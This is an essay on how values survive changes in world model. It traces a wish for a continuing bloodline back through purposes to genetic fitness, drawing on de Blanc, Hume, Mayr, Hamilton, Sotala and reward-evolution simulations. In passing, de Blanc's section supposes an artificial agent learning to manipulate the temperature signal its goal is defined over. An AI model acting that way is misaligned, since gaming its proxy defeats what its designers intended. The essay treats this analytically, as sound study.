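# Where to stop when a value is traced back to what it was for: the regress to evolutionary fitness

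## How tracing a value to its purpose can end at reproduction

When people learn that something they care about doesn't exist, they can ask what caring about it was for and serve that purpose instead. But that purpose had a purpose too, and anyone who keeps asking reaches the copying of genes within a few steps. Almost nobody accepts that as the aim of their life, so this regress to evolutionary fitness is a difficulty for this way of adapting values to a more accurate picture of the world.

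### Goals and the models behind them

A *world model* is an agent's picture of what exists and how it behaves. An agent that looks only one step ahead needs only a minimal one, since it just has to know which action is best now. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on what an agent must know to reach many different goals, points out that an agent planning with a model needs a more accurate one as its chain of sub-goals grows, because errors compound. Agents with distant goals therefore have the most reason to improve their models, and they also run the most risk of finding that the goal no longer fits the improved model.

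The risk arises because a goal is defined in terms of a model that somebody may later replace. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes a machine whose goal is an amount of diamond. Its designer has to tell it what diamond is. Diamond is carbon, and a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, but the designer then has to define a proton. If the designer defines it in terms of quarks, quarks may themselves be made of unknown particles.

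De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduced the term *ontological crisis* for the situation of an agent whose goal refers to something that its improved world model no longer contains. He imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has the task of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent cannot rank one plan above another until it settles what its goal now means.

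Defining the goal over the agent's own inputs would avoid the whole problem, because those inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build the agent want the region itself to be at the right temperature. A signal reporting that temperature is only a proxy, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

De Blanc's own method builds a map from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and a reverse map, chosen so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If $U$ is the old utility function (the rule that scores states by how desirable they are) and $\phi$ is the map from new to old, then the translated utility function is $U \circ \phi$, so a new state is worth whatever the old states it maps to were worth. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor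 it believes has four cells, and then discovers that the corridor has five. The best map his program found in ten runs sends the ends to the ends and splits the middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal is therefore to stand at the right-hand end of the five cells, which is what most people would have said. He describes the method as ad hoc, and as computationally intractable for large models.

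The corridor example works because the two models have nearly the same shape. Colthurst (2013) complained that even then the result may not be what the agent wanted. Suppose a robot thinks the world is a line of ten positions and wants to get as far along it as possible, then learns that there are a hundred. If every new position inherits the value of the old one that contained it, the robot has no reason to move from position 41 to position 49. A commenter replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic and so can smooth out the steps. That seems a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't address Colthurst's larger point that several translations will usually be well formed, and picking one takes further preferences about how to translate. He observes that humans evolved a liking for sugar and a fear of spiders, but not an adequate set of preferences about how to translate their values.

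### When the valued thing is missing altogether

Some discoveries reveal what a valued thing consists of. Others reveal that it was never there, and these are harder to repair.

When X turns out to consist of Y, a decent default rule is to feel about Y as one felt about X. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this with an imagined species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Its members could despair that the universe has no basic heat in it, or they could notice that warm water still contains heat, which they now understand better. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a reason to expect that values can often be rescued this way. Everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those that include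 tables and chairs, so a revolution in fundamental physics can leave human values intact. They add in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values when the *high* level shifts.

Religious belief is the usual example of a high-level shift. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, disagrees. He argues that a world of gods, self, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world without gods. His own example is a robot that collects spare change around the house and crashes when a prankster replaces its everyday model with particle physics. If the size of a crisis is the distance between two models, Dai has the stronger argument. But distance seems the wrong thing to measure when the problem is translating a value. One commenter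 on his essay remarked that it is far harder to deal with a component of one's model not being real than with its not being fundamental. The robot's coins are still in the house, as arrangements of particles, and somebody clever enough could teach it to find them. A believer who derived every duty from God's will has lost only one part of the old model, but nothing in the new model makes up that part.

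### Asking what the value was for

*Function-based translation* is a remedy for cases like the believer's. It restates a value in a new world model as the pursuit of whatever purpose the value originally served. Because the translation depends only on that purpose, the old object needs no counterpart in the new model.

People already reason this way without a name for it. Before aircraft, the owner of a field could think of the property as an area with a boundary around it. Aircraft raised the question of how far up the property went, which the boundary did not answer. It helps to ask what ownership is for. A plane flying high enough does not disturb the owner's use of the land, while having to get permission from every owner along the route would have made flying nearly impossible. Courts and legislatures eventually limited ownership to some height and allowed planes to fly above it.

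Some philosophers hold a similar idea in *conceptual engineering*, the branch of philosophy that tries to improve the concepts people think with. *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (Queloz, 2022) asks why anyone should let a revised concept govern their life. Queloz thinks the promising answer is that the new concept can serve the function that made the old one worth living by. Redefinition alone does not achieve this. Queloz discusses Ronald Dworkin's proposal to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people care about liberty because they do not want to be in someone else's power, and that this concern would remain however the word was defined.

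The method is appealing for ontological crises because it can preserve a value after its object is gone. It also seems to offer a principle for choosing among translations, which is to serve whatever the value was for. Colthurst had found no such principle, and Dai had worried that human world models are such a hodgepodge that no translation of human values would be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness.

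### The family's blood

A person might want their family's blood to continue and mean this literally. They believe that a substance passes from ancestors to parents to children and makes them one family, and that it ought not to die out.

Then the person learns that blood doesn't carry heredity. Francis Galton tested whether it did in 1871 by transfusing blood between rabbits of different varieties and then breeding from them, and the young showed no sign of the donors' traits. Parents pass on DNA, and each parent passes on only half, reshuffled for every child. A grandchild has about a quarter of a given grandparent's DNA. After ten generations the expected share is one part in 1,024, and because DNA is inherited in a limited number of blocks, a descendant that distant may have none of it.

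The default rule, that someone who values X should value Y if X turns out to be Y, gives poor guidance here. By that rule, one could tell a person who values "blood" to value DNA instead. But the person wanted something that lasts down the line, and DNA doesn't provide it, because one ancestor's contribution shrinks toward nothing over the generations.

So the person asks what the wish was for. It picked out certain children as belonging to the family, blood being the test of who was one's own. What was belonging for? It brought attachment and mutual support: people who count as family feed one another, take one another's side and look after the old. And what was the attachment for? Children whose relatives are attached to them are more likely to live and to have children themselves, so it was for surviving offspring. Surviving offspring, in turn, carry copies of their parents' genes into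 the next generation. There the questions run out. Written in a line, the *chain of purposes* is:

bloodline → children who belong to the family → attachment and mutual support → surviving offspring → copies of genes

The person could have given the first two answers at the kitchen table. The last two need a theory.

### Selection, adaptation and inclusive fitness

According to the theory of natural selection, if the members of a population differ in ways that their offspring inherit and that affect how many offspring they leave, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. The process involves no foresight, but over enough time it produces *adaptations*, traits that exist because they raised their bearers' reproductive success in past environments.

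That definition lets biologists say what a trait is for. A heart radiates heat, makes a noise and pumps blood. What Queloz calls the aetiological account of function identifies a trait's function by its causal history. On this account, pumping blood is the heart's function because that effect explains why hearts still exist. Since only past effects count, a trait can have a function in this sense even if it does its bearer no good today.

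The theory easily explains attachment between parents and children, and it can also explain help given to other relatives. An animal that helps its sister raise her young spends effort it could have spent on its own, but W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why selection need not eliminate such behavior. A sister is likely to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that leads an animal to help her can spread through her offspring as well as through the animal's own. *Inclusive fitness* takes this into account by adding an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its own reproduction. It counts only the difference the individual made, not all of the relatives' offspring.

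Hamilton's rule states when selection favours helping:

$$rb > c$$

$c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, $b$ is the number the relative gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a gene in one of them is also in the other by recent common descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the helper loses one child and the relative gains three, $rb$ for a full sister is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favours helping. For a first cousin it is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so selection works against helping. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for selection to favour it.

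The rule explains why the chain ends in copies of genes rather than one link earlier, at offspring. Relatedness matters in the formula only because relatives carry the same genes. The chain goes no further because the copying served no further end; the genes still around are simply those that were copied. All of this applies even if the wish for a continuing bloodline is not itself an adaptation, and it may well be a product of custom. It is enough that the attachment it supported is an adaptation.

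### The argument for serving fitness

Put as an argument, with "fitness" short for inclusive fitness, the regress runs as follows.

1. When a value has lost its object, its translation should serve what the value served.
2. Each end that the value served, short of the last, itself served a further end.
3. The chain of further ends stops at fitness.
4. The deepest end in the chain is the true one, the end that the value was really about.
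5. So the translation should serve fitness.

Applied to the person in the example, the conclusion gives strange advice. Adopting a child and raising it as one of the family provides everything named in the second and third links, and it does next to nothing for the parent's fitness. A man who donates to a sperm bank and has forty children whom he never meets has done very well by his genes, with no belonging and no attachment anywhere in it. If step 5 is right, the person who mourned the family's blood should envy the donor and regard the adoption as a mistake. Most people will not accept that, including people who accept all the biology. (Whether they pursue fitness anyway, without admitting it, is a separate and partly empirical matter; the usual answer is that they carry out habits which selection built and do not aim at what it built them for.)

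If the conclusion is false, either a premise is false or a word changes meaning partway through the argument. Premise 3 looks the safest, at least where the links really are adaptations. Premise 2 is open to doubt wherever somebody cares about an end for its own sake. For example, a mother may love her son for no further purpose, even if there is an explanation of why mothers love their sons.

Premise 1 depends on what "served" means. Queloz writes that selection for certain effects can explain how people came by a concept while leaving open why they should care about those effects now. He would take the functions that guide revision from people's present concerns, the ones they would still endorse on reflection. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, likewise look to functions that matter normatively, roughly those that give people a reason to have the concept. Premise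 1 is plausible if "served" refers to functions of either kind, but then premises 2 and 3 have to be about ends of the same kind, and natural selection does not supply those.

Premise 4 has the least support. Biology can establish that one explanation is deeper than another, but the idea that one purpose is the *true* one has to come from outside biology.

Even without premise 4, the person still has no bloodline and has to decide what to care about now. The chain offers several candidates above the last link, and choosing one on principle takes a *stopping rule*, which specifies the link at which a translation should stop. A rule could, for example, select the nearest end that still exists, the motives that evolution built, or whatever the person would endorse after informed reflection. Different rules can select different links in the same chain, so the reason for rejecting fitness must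 also determine where to stop instead.

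## Writing out the chain and separating the kinds of purpose in it

The word "for" has several meanings, but the chain from bloodline to genes uses the same arrow four times, as if each step were the same relation. A woman saves money for a house, a dog begs for scraps because begging has brought scraps before, and a heart is for pumping blood. Only the first example requires somebody to have the end in mind, and the argument for serving fitness omits that difference.

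### Four kinds of link

A chain of purposes can contain four kinds of link.

- In a means-and-ends link, a person wants one thing in order to get another. The test is whether the person would drop the means on learning that it doesn't bring the end.
- In a learned link, a person has a habit or a liking because rewards followed it in the past. A boy whose grandfather praised him for reciting the names of their ancestors may still enjoy genealogy at fifty. The praise explains the enjoyment, but he doesn't read parish registers in order to get praise.
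- In a cultural link, people have a custom or an idea because earlier people copied it more readily than its rivals. They may have copied it for its usefulness, or only because someone they admired had it.
- In a selected link, the trait is an adaptation, and natural selection explains why people have it.

One behavior can have all four kinds of link. A mother feeds her baby because he is hungry and she wants him to be comfortable. He has gone quiet every time she fed him, which rewarded her for doing it. Her own mother taught her to feed a crying baby, and mothers who fed their babies left more descendants than mothers who didn't. These explanations can all be true, but only the one about his comfort describes her own reason for feeding him.

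### Where a person's reasons end

Philosophers had noticed long before Darwin that chains of reasons have to stop. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the choosing would go on to infinity and leave desire "empty and vain". He was looking for a chief good, and Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, takes him to mean that everyone has, or should have, a single end. But the regress shows only that each chain of reasons stops somewhere, and different chains could stop in different places.

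Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If someone then asks why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume adds that the man might instead have said he wants health because he needs it to do his work, which he does for money, and money is the instrument of pleasure. His wish for health can therefore be traced to two stopping places, avoiding pain and getting pleasure.

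Hume thinks some chains stop at something other than pleasure or pain. He points out that a hungry person wants to eat, and the pleasure comes from getting what he wanted. Similarly, a man with no vanity takes no delight in praise. Hume thinks affection for other people works the same way. He describes a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies, and he asks what interest of her own she could have been pursuing.

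Premise 3 of the argument for fitness is that the chain of further ends stops at fitness. If "served" refers to a person's reasons, this premise is false for almost everyone, because their chains stop at health, pleasure, a friend or a child.

A biologist can explain why people hate pain, which Hume's man could not. Pain makes animals pull away from whatever is injuring them, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly without noticing. But this does not add a link to Hume's chain, because he was asking what people hope to gain by avoiding pain, and they don't avoid it just to prevent injury. A patient facing an operation asks for an anaesthetic even though the surgeon will cut just as deep. If pain mattered to the patient only as a sign of injury, the anaesthetic would be worthless.

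### Proximate and ultimate explanation

Biologists have standard terms for keeping such questions apart. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on a particular night in August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a mass of cold air then set it off. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so natural selection favoured a readiness to migrate. The first is a *proximate explanation*, which describes the mechanism at work in the organism now, and the second is an *ultimate explanation*, which describes why selection favoured that mechanism. Mayr held that a full explanation of anything in biology requires both.

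Hume and Mayr use the word "ultimate" in different senses. Hume's "ultimate ends" of human actions are the things people want for their own sake. Those wants are mechanisms at work in people now, so they are proximate in Mayr's vocabulary. Mayr's ultimate causes are ultimate only in that they lie further back in history. Some of the appeal of premise 4, that the deepest end in the chain is the true one, may come from confusing the two senses.

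In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behavior, divided the field more finely, into four questions: what mechanism produces a behavior, how it develops during an individual's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved from the behavior of ancestors. The Boise State University textbook chapter *Tinbergen's Four Questions* classifies survival value and ancestry as ultimate, which leaves mechanism and development as proximate. Only the survival question concerns what a behavior is for. A biologist could describe the hormones behind parental attachment, its growth in infancy and its ancestry among mammals without mentioning a purpose.

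Learned links belong under development. Cultural links are harder to place, because an idea reaches each person through learning but also has a history in the population, in which some versions spread and others die out.

### Labelling the bloodline chain

With these distinctions the person who mourned the family's blood can go back and label the arrows.

| Link | Kind | What makes the link hold |
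|---|---|---|
| Bloodline → children who belong to the family | Means and ends, with a cultural link behind it | The person used blood as the test of who was family, and earlier generations had handed that test down |
| Belonging → attachment and mutual support | Means and ends for some people, learned for others | The person wants the support, or grew up associating belonging with care |
| Attachment → surviving offspring | Selected | Ancestors who were attached to their relatives left more descendants |
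| Surviving offspring → copies of genes | Selected, but barely a separate step | The offspring carry the copies |

Using blood to decide who is family looks cultural because other societies use other tests. Under Islamic law, for example, a woman who breastfeeds another woman's baby makes the baby kin to her own children, whom it may not later marry. The link between blood and family is also one of means and ends if the person cared about blood because it picked out the family. That person can stop caring about blood fairly easily on learning that it never picked out the family. Someone who cared about blood for itself would find this harder, and would have to say that there was no further reason behind caring about it.

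People also differ in whether they want belonging for the sake of attachment and support. One way to find out is to ask whether they would still want to belong to a family that could give them no affection or help. Anyone who says yes wants belonging for itself.

The kind of purpose changes for everyone at the third arrow. Hardly anybody loves their relatives as a means to having surviving offspring in the family. A father wants his daughter to live because he loves her, so reading the arrow as his reason for loving her would get his psychology backwards. Selection explains his love by the survival of earlier children whose parents loved them.

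The last arrow adds very little. A child has carried copies of its parents' genes since conception, so carrying them isn't a further result of surviving. The arrow matters for the accounting, because counting gene copies means counting nephews as well as sons, but it doesn't lead to a new event that the earlier links bring about.

### Whether the argument equivocates

The doubt about "served" in premise 1 is that the argument equivocates, starting with a person's reasons for having a value and ending with the causes of their having it. Suppose a clerk files a form because his manager told him to, and she told him to because she was in a bad mood. Each step explains the one before, but we wouldn't infer that he files the form for the sake of her mood.

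Defenders of the argument can answer that selected functions are real purposes. A heart that doesn't pump is failing at something, and a doctor can tell this without asking what anyone wants. The philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed the aetiological account of function in 1973, meant it to cover designed things too, so that a heart is for pumping in the same sense that a doorbell is for announcing visitors. If "for" has that same sense at every step of the chain, there is no equivocation.

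I think this answer preserves the chain but makes premise 1 untenable. If we use Wright's sense throughout, premise 1 becomes the claim that when a value has lost its object, its translation should serve whichever effect explains why the value exists.

Two cases count against that. The man who enjoys genealogy because his grandfather praised him might find that the parish registers he relies on are forgeries. On this reading he should now look for praise, but he wants to know who his ancestors were. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* lists jealousy among the things that selection favoured in humans. A husband who learns that his supposed rival never existed has lost the object of his jealousy. He doesn't then have to find another way to serve the function jealousy was selected for, such as by keeping his wife from meeting men.

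So the argument needs "served" to refer to reasons in premise 1 and to causes in premise 3. Its defenders could connect the two senses by adding a premise that people ought to adopt the ends their traits were selected for. Like premise 4, that premise would need support from outside biology.

### Chains that don't reach fitness

Premise 3 also has trouble as biology. It looked safe for links that really are adaptations, but many traits are not adaptations.

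Some traits are by-products. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated this in 1979 with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The spaces came with the arches, though mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for the mosaics. Similarly, selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, not because it makes blood red. A value could also be a by-product. The belief that a substance unites a family may be a side effect of a general human habit of attributing hidden essences to kinds of things. If so, the belief has a cause, but it did not evolve to serve a purpose.

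Other traits spread by *drift*, the random change in how common variants are when some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a population of $N$ individuals with two copies of each gene, a new variant that doesn't affect reproduction has a $1/(2N)$ chance of eventually replacing all the others, which is one in 1,000 for 500 individuals. Chance also eliminates most useful variants while they are rare, so one that raises reproduction by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. Drift is a poor explanation of anything as elaborate as parental attachment, which depends on many parts working together. It more plausibly explains small inherited differences in temperament between people or populations.

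Culture breaks the chain in another way. Ramsey and De Block, in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused*, give celibacy as an example of a practice that people adopt even though it is a biological dead end. A gene for lifelong celibacy would have trouble reaching the next generation, but a celibate teacher can pass the practice to any number of pupils. Ramsey and De Block note that people learn from peers, distant relations and even their own children. A chain that starts with the value of celibacy might therefore end in copies of the practice rather than copies of genes.

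One could try to trace such chains back to fitness with two arguments. The first is that celibates help their relatives. For this to hold under Hamilton's rule, a monk who would otherwise have had two children must enable his brothers and sisters to have more than four extra children between them. Some monks may manage that, but it needs measuring in each case. The second argument is that selection built the capacity to learn from other people, so whatever people learn serves fitness indirectly. But selection can favour a capacity that is useful on average even when many of the things people learn with it are useless or harmful to reproduction.

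Gould and Lewontin also accused biologists of inventing a plausible adaptive story for a trait and, when it failed, inventing another, without considering that the trait might not be an adaptation. With animals, biologists can often test such a story. To find out why black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from the nest after a chick hatches, Tinbergen and his colleagues put broken shells at various distances from gull eggs. Predators took more of the eggs with shells close by. We can't run that kind of experiment on our Pleistocene ancestors to find out why people care about honour or bloodlines.

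The evidence that selection favored parental attachment is much better than for most human values, since mammals generally care for their young and the young die without that care. This evidence supports the third arrow of the bloodline chain but not the first. For some other values, the evidence may not support any selected link.

### Whether fitness is a goal or a measure

Even if every link in a chain is an adaptation, it is doubtful that fitness is the kind of thing that could be its last purpose.

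Sotala argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the goal of selection. His post disputes the argument that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness but humans don't pursue it, so an AI may likewise not pursue what its developers train it for. In his main example, a breeder with 100 peppered moths prefers light ones. The light version of a gene makes up 60 per cent of the copies in the population and the dark version 40 per cent. The breeder breeds from all 36 moths that have two light copies, three-quarters of the 48 that have one of each, and half of the 16 that have two dark copies. The light version's share rises to 67.5 per cent in the next generation.

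If each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 light copies have become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones 2,600. That gives a fitness of 45 for the light version and 32.5 for the dark. But the breeder was selecting for lightness, so these numbers measure the advantage lightness had. Whatever trait the breeder had chosen to favour would have had the higher fitness. Sotala thinks the same holds when birds do the selecting. Predators in England favoured light moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then light ones again as pollution fell.

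Selection doesn't even reliably raise a population's average fitness. Sotala gives an example from an evolution textbook in which a bush evolves a trunk. While trees are rare, they shade their neighbours and take the water, so they spread. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and spend energy on trunks, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

One commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* replied that the target of selection only seems to change. On this view, animals that move from a cold place to a warm one have always been under selection for having long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is not. Extended to every circumstance, this becomes a gigantic conditional strategy that selection always favours, which is inclusive fitness under another description. In answer to a related objection, Sotala thought it significant that selection can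 favour exactly opposite traits at different times. For example, making a toxin and its antidote helps bacteria while few others do it, but harms them once every survivor is immune.

The commenter seems right that one description can cover all these cases. But the branches of the gigantic strategy have only one thing in common, which is that each leaves more copies in its own circumstances. The description summarises what selection does, but it doesn't show that selection has an aim, and selection has none because it has no foresight. The strategy is also far too large for any organism to carry, as the commenter accepts.

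Philosophers of biology have a parallel dispute over whether fitness belongs in the theory. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness and concludes that, under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning it. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, contrasts definitions that require differences in fitness with definitions that require a trait to have a causal role. Ramsey and De Block reply that those who would eliminate fitness avoid only the word, because organisms differ in fitness whenever physical differences between them cause differences in reproduction.

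Even if Ramsey and De Block are right, a cause need not be a goal. Matthen and Ariew (2002) describe the common view that an organism's overall competitive advantage, which they call vernacular fitness, is a cause of evolutionary change. Someone could accept that view and still deny that evolution was for the sake of advantage, just as a stone rolls because of a slope but not for the sake of it.

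A defender of the regress can fairly drop the word "fitness" and say that the last link is the copying of genes, which is a real event and not a number. But anyone who took up copying as an aim would need to know how to count the copies. Ariew and Lewontin argued in 2004 that the everyday idea of an organism well suited to its surroundings doesn't correspond to the reproductive rates that population geneticists calculate. They also argued that which rate predicts evolutionary change depends on how the organisms live and reproduce.

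The ways of counting can give different results even in simple cases. A couple with three children, in a population where couples average four, leave more copies of their genes than they started with but a smaller share of the gene pool. In a population that grows by 2 per cent a year, a child born twenty years from now adds only about two-thirds as much to the parents' share as a child born today, while in a shrinking population the later child adds more. Over one bad year and one good year, a type that leaves two offspring every year has the same yearly average as a type that leaves one in the bad year and three in the good year. But if each generation lives for a year, a single founder of the steady type has four descendants at the end of the two years, and a single founder of the variable type has three.

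Biologists choose among these measures based on what they are trying to predict. A person who has lost a value and wants to know what to care about now isn't trying to predict gene frequencies, so they have no similar basis for choosing.

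## Checking whether people pursue reproductive fitness

The argument for serving fitness would be much stronger if people already pursued fitness without admitting it. A father who believed he wanted his daughter to live because he loved her would actually want her to live so that he could have descendants. The third arrow of the bloodline chain would then give his reason as well as the cause of his love, and "served" could mean the same thing throughout the argument. Evolutionary psychologists mostly deny that human motives work this way, but some biologists have come close to saying that they do.

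### Two accounts of the same behavior

Robin Dunbar, who studies the evolution of social behavior, suggested in 1988 that social arrangements vary within a species because a single deep rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity, would have different results in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, quote Dunbar as an example of a view they reject. They hold that selection in past environments built psychological mechanisms, and that these mechanisms produce behavior today whether or not it helps reproduction. In 1992 they used the term *adaptation-executer* for a creature that runs such mechanisms rather than working out how to maximise its fitness.

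While an environment stays much as it was, the two accounts predict the same behavior. On both, a hungry forager who finds honey eats it. They predict different behavior when conditions change faster than selection can follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, popularized an example in a 2007 essay, and *Adaptation Executors*, by Yudkowsky and Grognor, summarizes it. If taste buds tracked fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but they don't. Calories were often scarce for our ancestors, so those who liked sugar and fat ate more of what they lacked. Their descendants inherited the liking and still have it where calories are plentiful and it may harm their health.

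Another biologist, Austin Hughes, complained in 1987 that appealing to past advantages is a weak method. He thought any biological explanation of a widespread behavior must rest on what the behavior contributes to fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides answer that this gets the order of causes wrong. People receive their genes at conception, before they meet any of the conditions they will live in, and today's differences in reproduction can shape only later generations. A behavior that suits present conditions does so because they still resemble earlier ones. Tooby and Cosmides seem right about causes. Hughes still has a point about evidence, since researchers can count the children people have today but can only infer what happened in the Pleistocene.

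People sensibly describe a chess computer as trying to win, even though it only executes instructions. It estimates how good each position is for winning and picks its moves by that estimate. Executing adaptations might likewise be how organisms try to maximise their fitness, in which case the two accounts would not conflict. But if people chose by estimating fitness in the same way, news about fitness would change what they wanted.

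The test for a means-and-ends link applies here too. If people wanted sex only as a means to reproduction, they would lose interest in it on learning that the pill makes conception unlikely, and hardly anyone does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the writer says he knows that his sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, and that knowing this doesn't turn the drive into a wish to reproduce.

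Someone could reply that people pursue fitness unconsciously and that their conscious reasons are only flattering rationalizations. People do have motives they aren't aware of, but an unconscious pursuit of fitness should still show up in what they do when they can have sex without reproducing or reproduce without having sex. If defenders of this view also count vasectomies and lifelong celibacy as attempts to maximize fitness based on mistaken expectations, their claim is compatible with any behavior, so it makes no predictions.

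### Why selection builds drives for things close at hand

In an earlier paper, *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) argue that a general drive for fitness could not have produced adaptive behaviour. They imagine an individual whose only rule is to maximise its inclusive fitness. As a simplified measure of success, it counts the grandchildren it has by the end of its life. It then has to decide whether to eat fruit or faeces.

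A person choosing a diet by its effect on the number of grandchildren has to decide today, but the grandchildren arrive two generations later. Even then, the person could infer little about the diet from their number, having only one life and no way to compare it with an otherwise identical life on the other food. Watching other people might help, but their families differ in size for many reasons. Besides, if some people make risky experiments and others only watch, the watchers do better, and selection removes the experimenters. Choosing by smell would work, but only for someone who already has a more specific drive. Dung flies find the smell of faeces attractive, so human disgust at it is knowledge that selection has built in.

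*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay comparing markets, evolution and machine learning, describes a similar problem for a company whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years its managers make millions of decisions, such as whom to hire and where to rent. If the company fails, they can't tell whether to blame the accountant, the research budget or the choice of city. Across many companies, good decisions will turn up more often among the survivors, but learning this way is slow and very expensive. Natural selection can work this way because it acts over many lives, but an individual has only one and never sees how its remote descendants get on.

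The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Cosmides and Tooby ask what a person with only the general rule should do when a tiger bounds toward them. The rule doesn't exclude filing one's toenails or singing a song, so the person would have to generate possibilities at random and estimate how many grandchildren each would bring. Someone with a specialised fear of predators would consider only running, fighting and hiding.

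Also, no single signal shows that something is bad for fitness, because the same behavior can be a mistake in one situation and correct in another. Having sex with a brother is a mistake, but so is refusing him help that he badly needs and that is easy to give. A person who needs help should go to relatives first, but should stay away from them when ill with something contagious. A creature that somehow learned in one of these situations that avoiding its brother was good for its fitness would make a mistake by avoiding him in another.

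Selection favoured drives that respond to things an animal can detect in time to act on, such as sweetness, pain or a crying infant, and that were correlated with reproduction in the past. Several drives together can approximate fitness better than any one of them. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) describe separate circuits in the hypothalamus for feeding, drinking and mating, and treat each human goal as a different stand-in for fitness. They suggest that the goals approximate fitness better in balance than when someone pursues one to excess, as in addiction.

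The argument works well against a mind with only the one rule, which Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, compares to a chess program whose only instruction is "win". It works less well against a mind that has all the specialised drives and also wants as many descendants as possible. Such a mind could pursue that want using the information built into its other drives, and people today can look up how many grandchildren large families tend to have. Selection would probably favour such a want if it appeared.

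A desire for fitness would perhaps have made little difference in the past, because without reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and became attached to babies had descendants whether or not they wanted them. This is plausible, but it is the kind of untested adaptive story that Gould and Lewontin criticized. Observing people is a better way to find out whether they desire fitness alongside the other things they want.

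### Simulated creatures with evolved rewards

Around 2010 the computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto, the psychologist Richard Lewis and other colleagues tested part of this reasoning in simulations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Designers normally reward the program for doing what they want. Singh and his colleagues instead scored each simulated creature's whole life with a fitness measure, but let the creature learn from a reward function that could differ from that measure. They then searched a large set of reward functions for those that led to the highest fitness.

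In one experiment, a creature moved about a small grid containing two boxes, and its fitness was the time it spent not hungry. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of its life. A creature rewarded only for being fed had nothing to learn from during that time. The best reward functions also rewarded the creature for opening boxes, so it was already good at opening them when the food appeared. An observer who knew nothing of the set-up might have said, correctly, that the creature liked opening boxes.

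A companion paper by Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis traced the advantage of such rewards to the creature's limitations. A creature that could plan perfectly would do best with the fitness measure itself as its reward, but one that can look only a few steps ahead may do better with something else. This supports the explanation from slow feedback and limited computation. But the simulated worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose which rewards to include in the search. The simulations show that choosing creatures by fitness can produce creatures that want something else, but they can't show that this happened to humans.

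Later researchers have extended the method. In 2020 Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, including Singh, had a program learn reward functions over many simulated lifetimes instead of searching a fixed list. Some of the learned rewards made agents explore places they were unsure about, and the rewards could also help types of learner the program hadn't trained with. In 2022 Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan reported that simulated agents often gathered more when their reward also depended on what they had come to expect and on how their results compared with a standard. They suggested that this could explain why people get used to good fortune so quickly.

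### What people do when they can choose

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and the World Health Organization estimated that 874 million women were using modern methods in 2021. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women worldwide now have 2.25 live births on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* reports that the average is below 2.1, the usual estimate of what keeps a population constant, in more than half of all countries, and below 1.4 in nearly a fifth.

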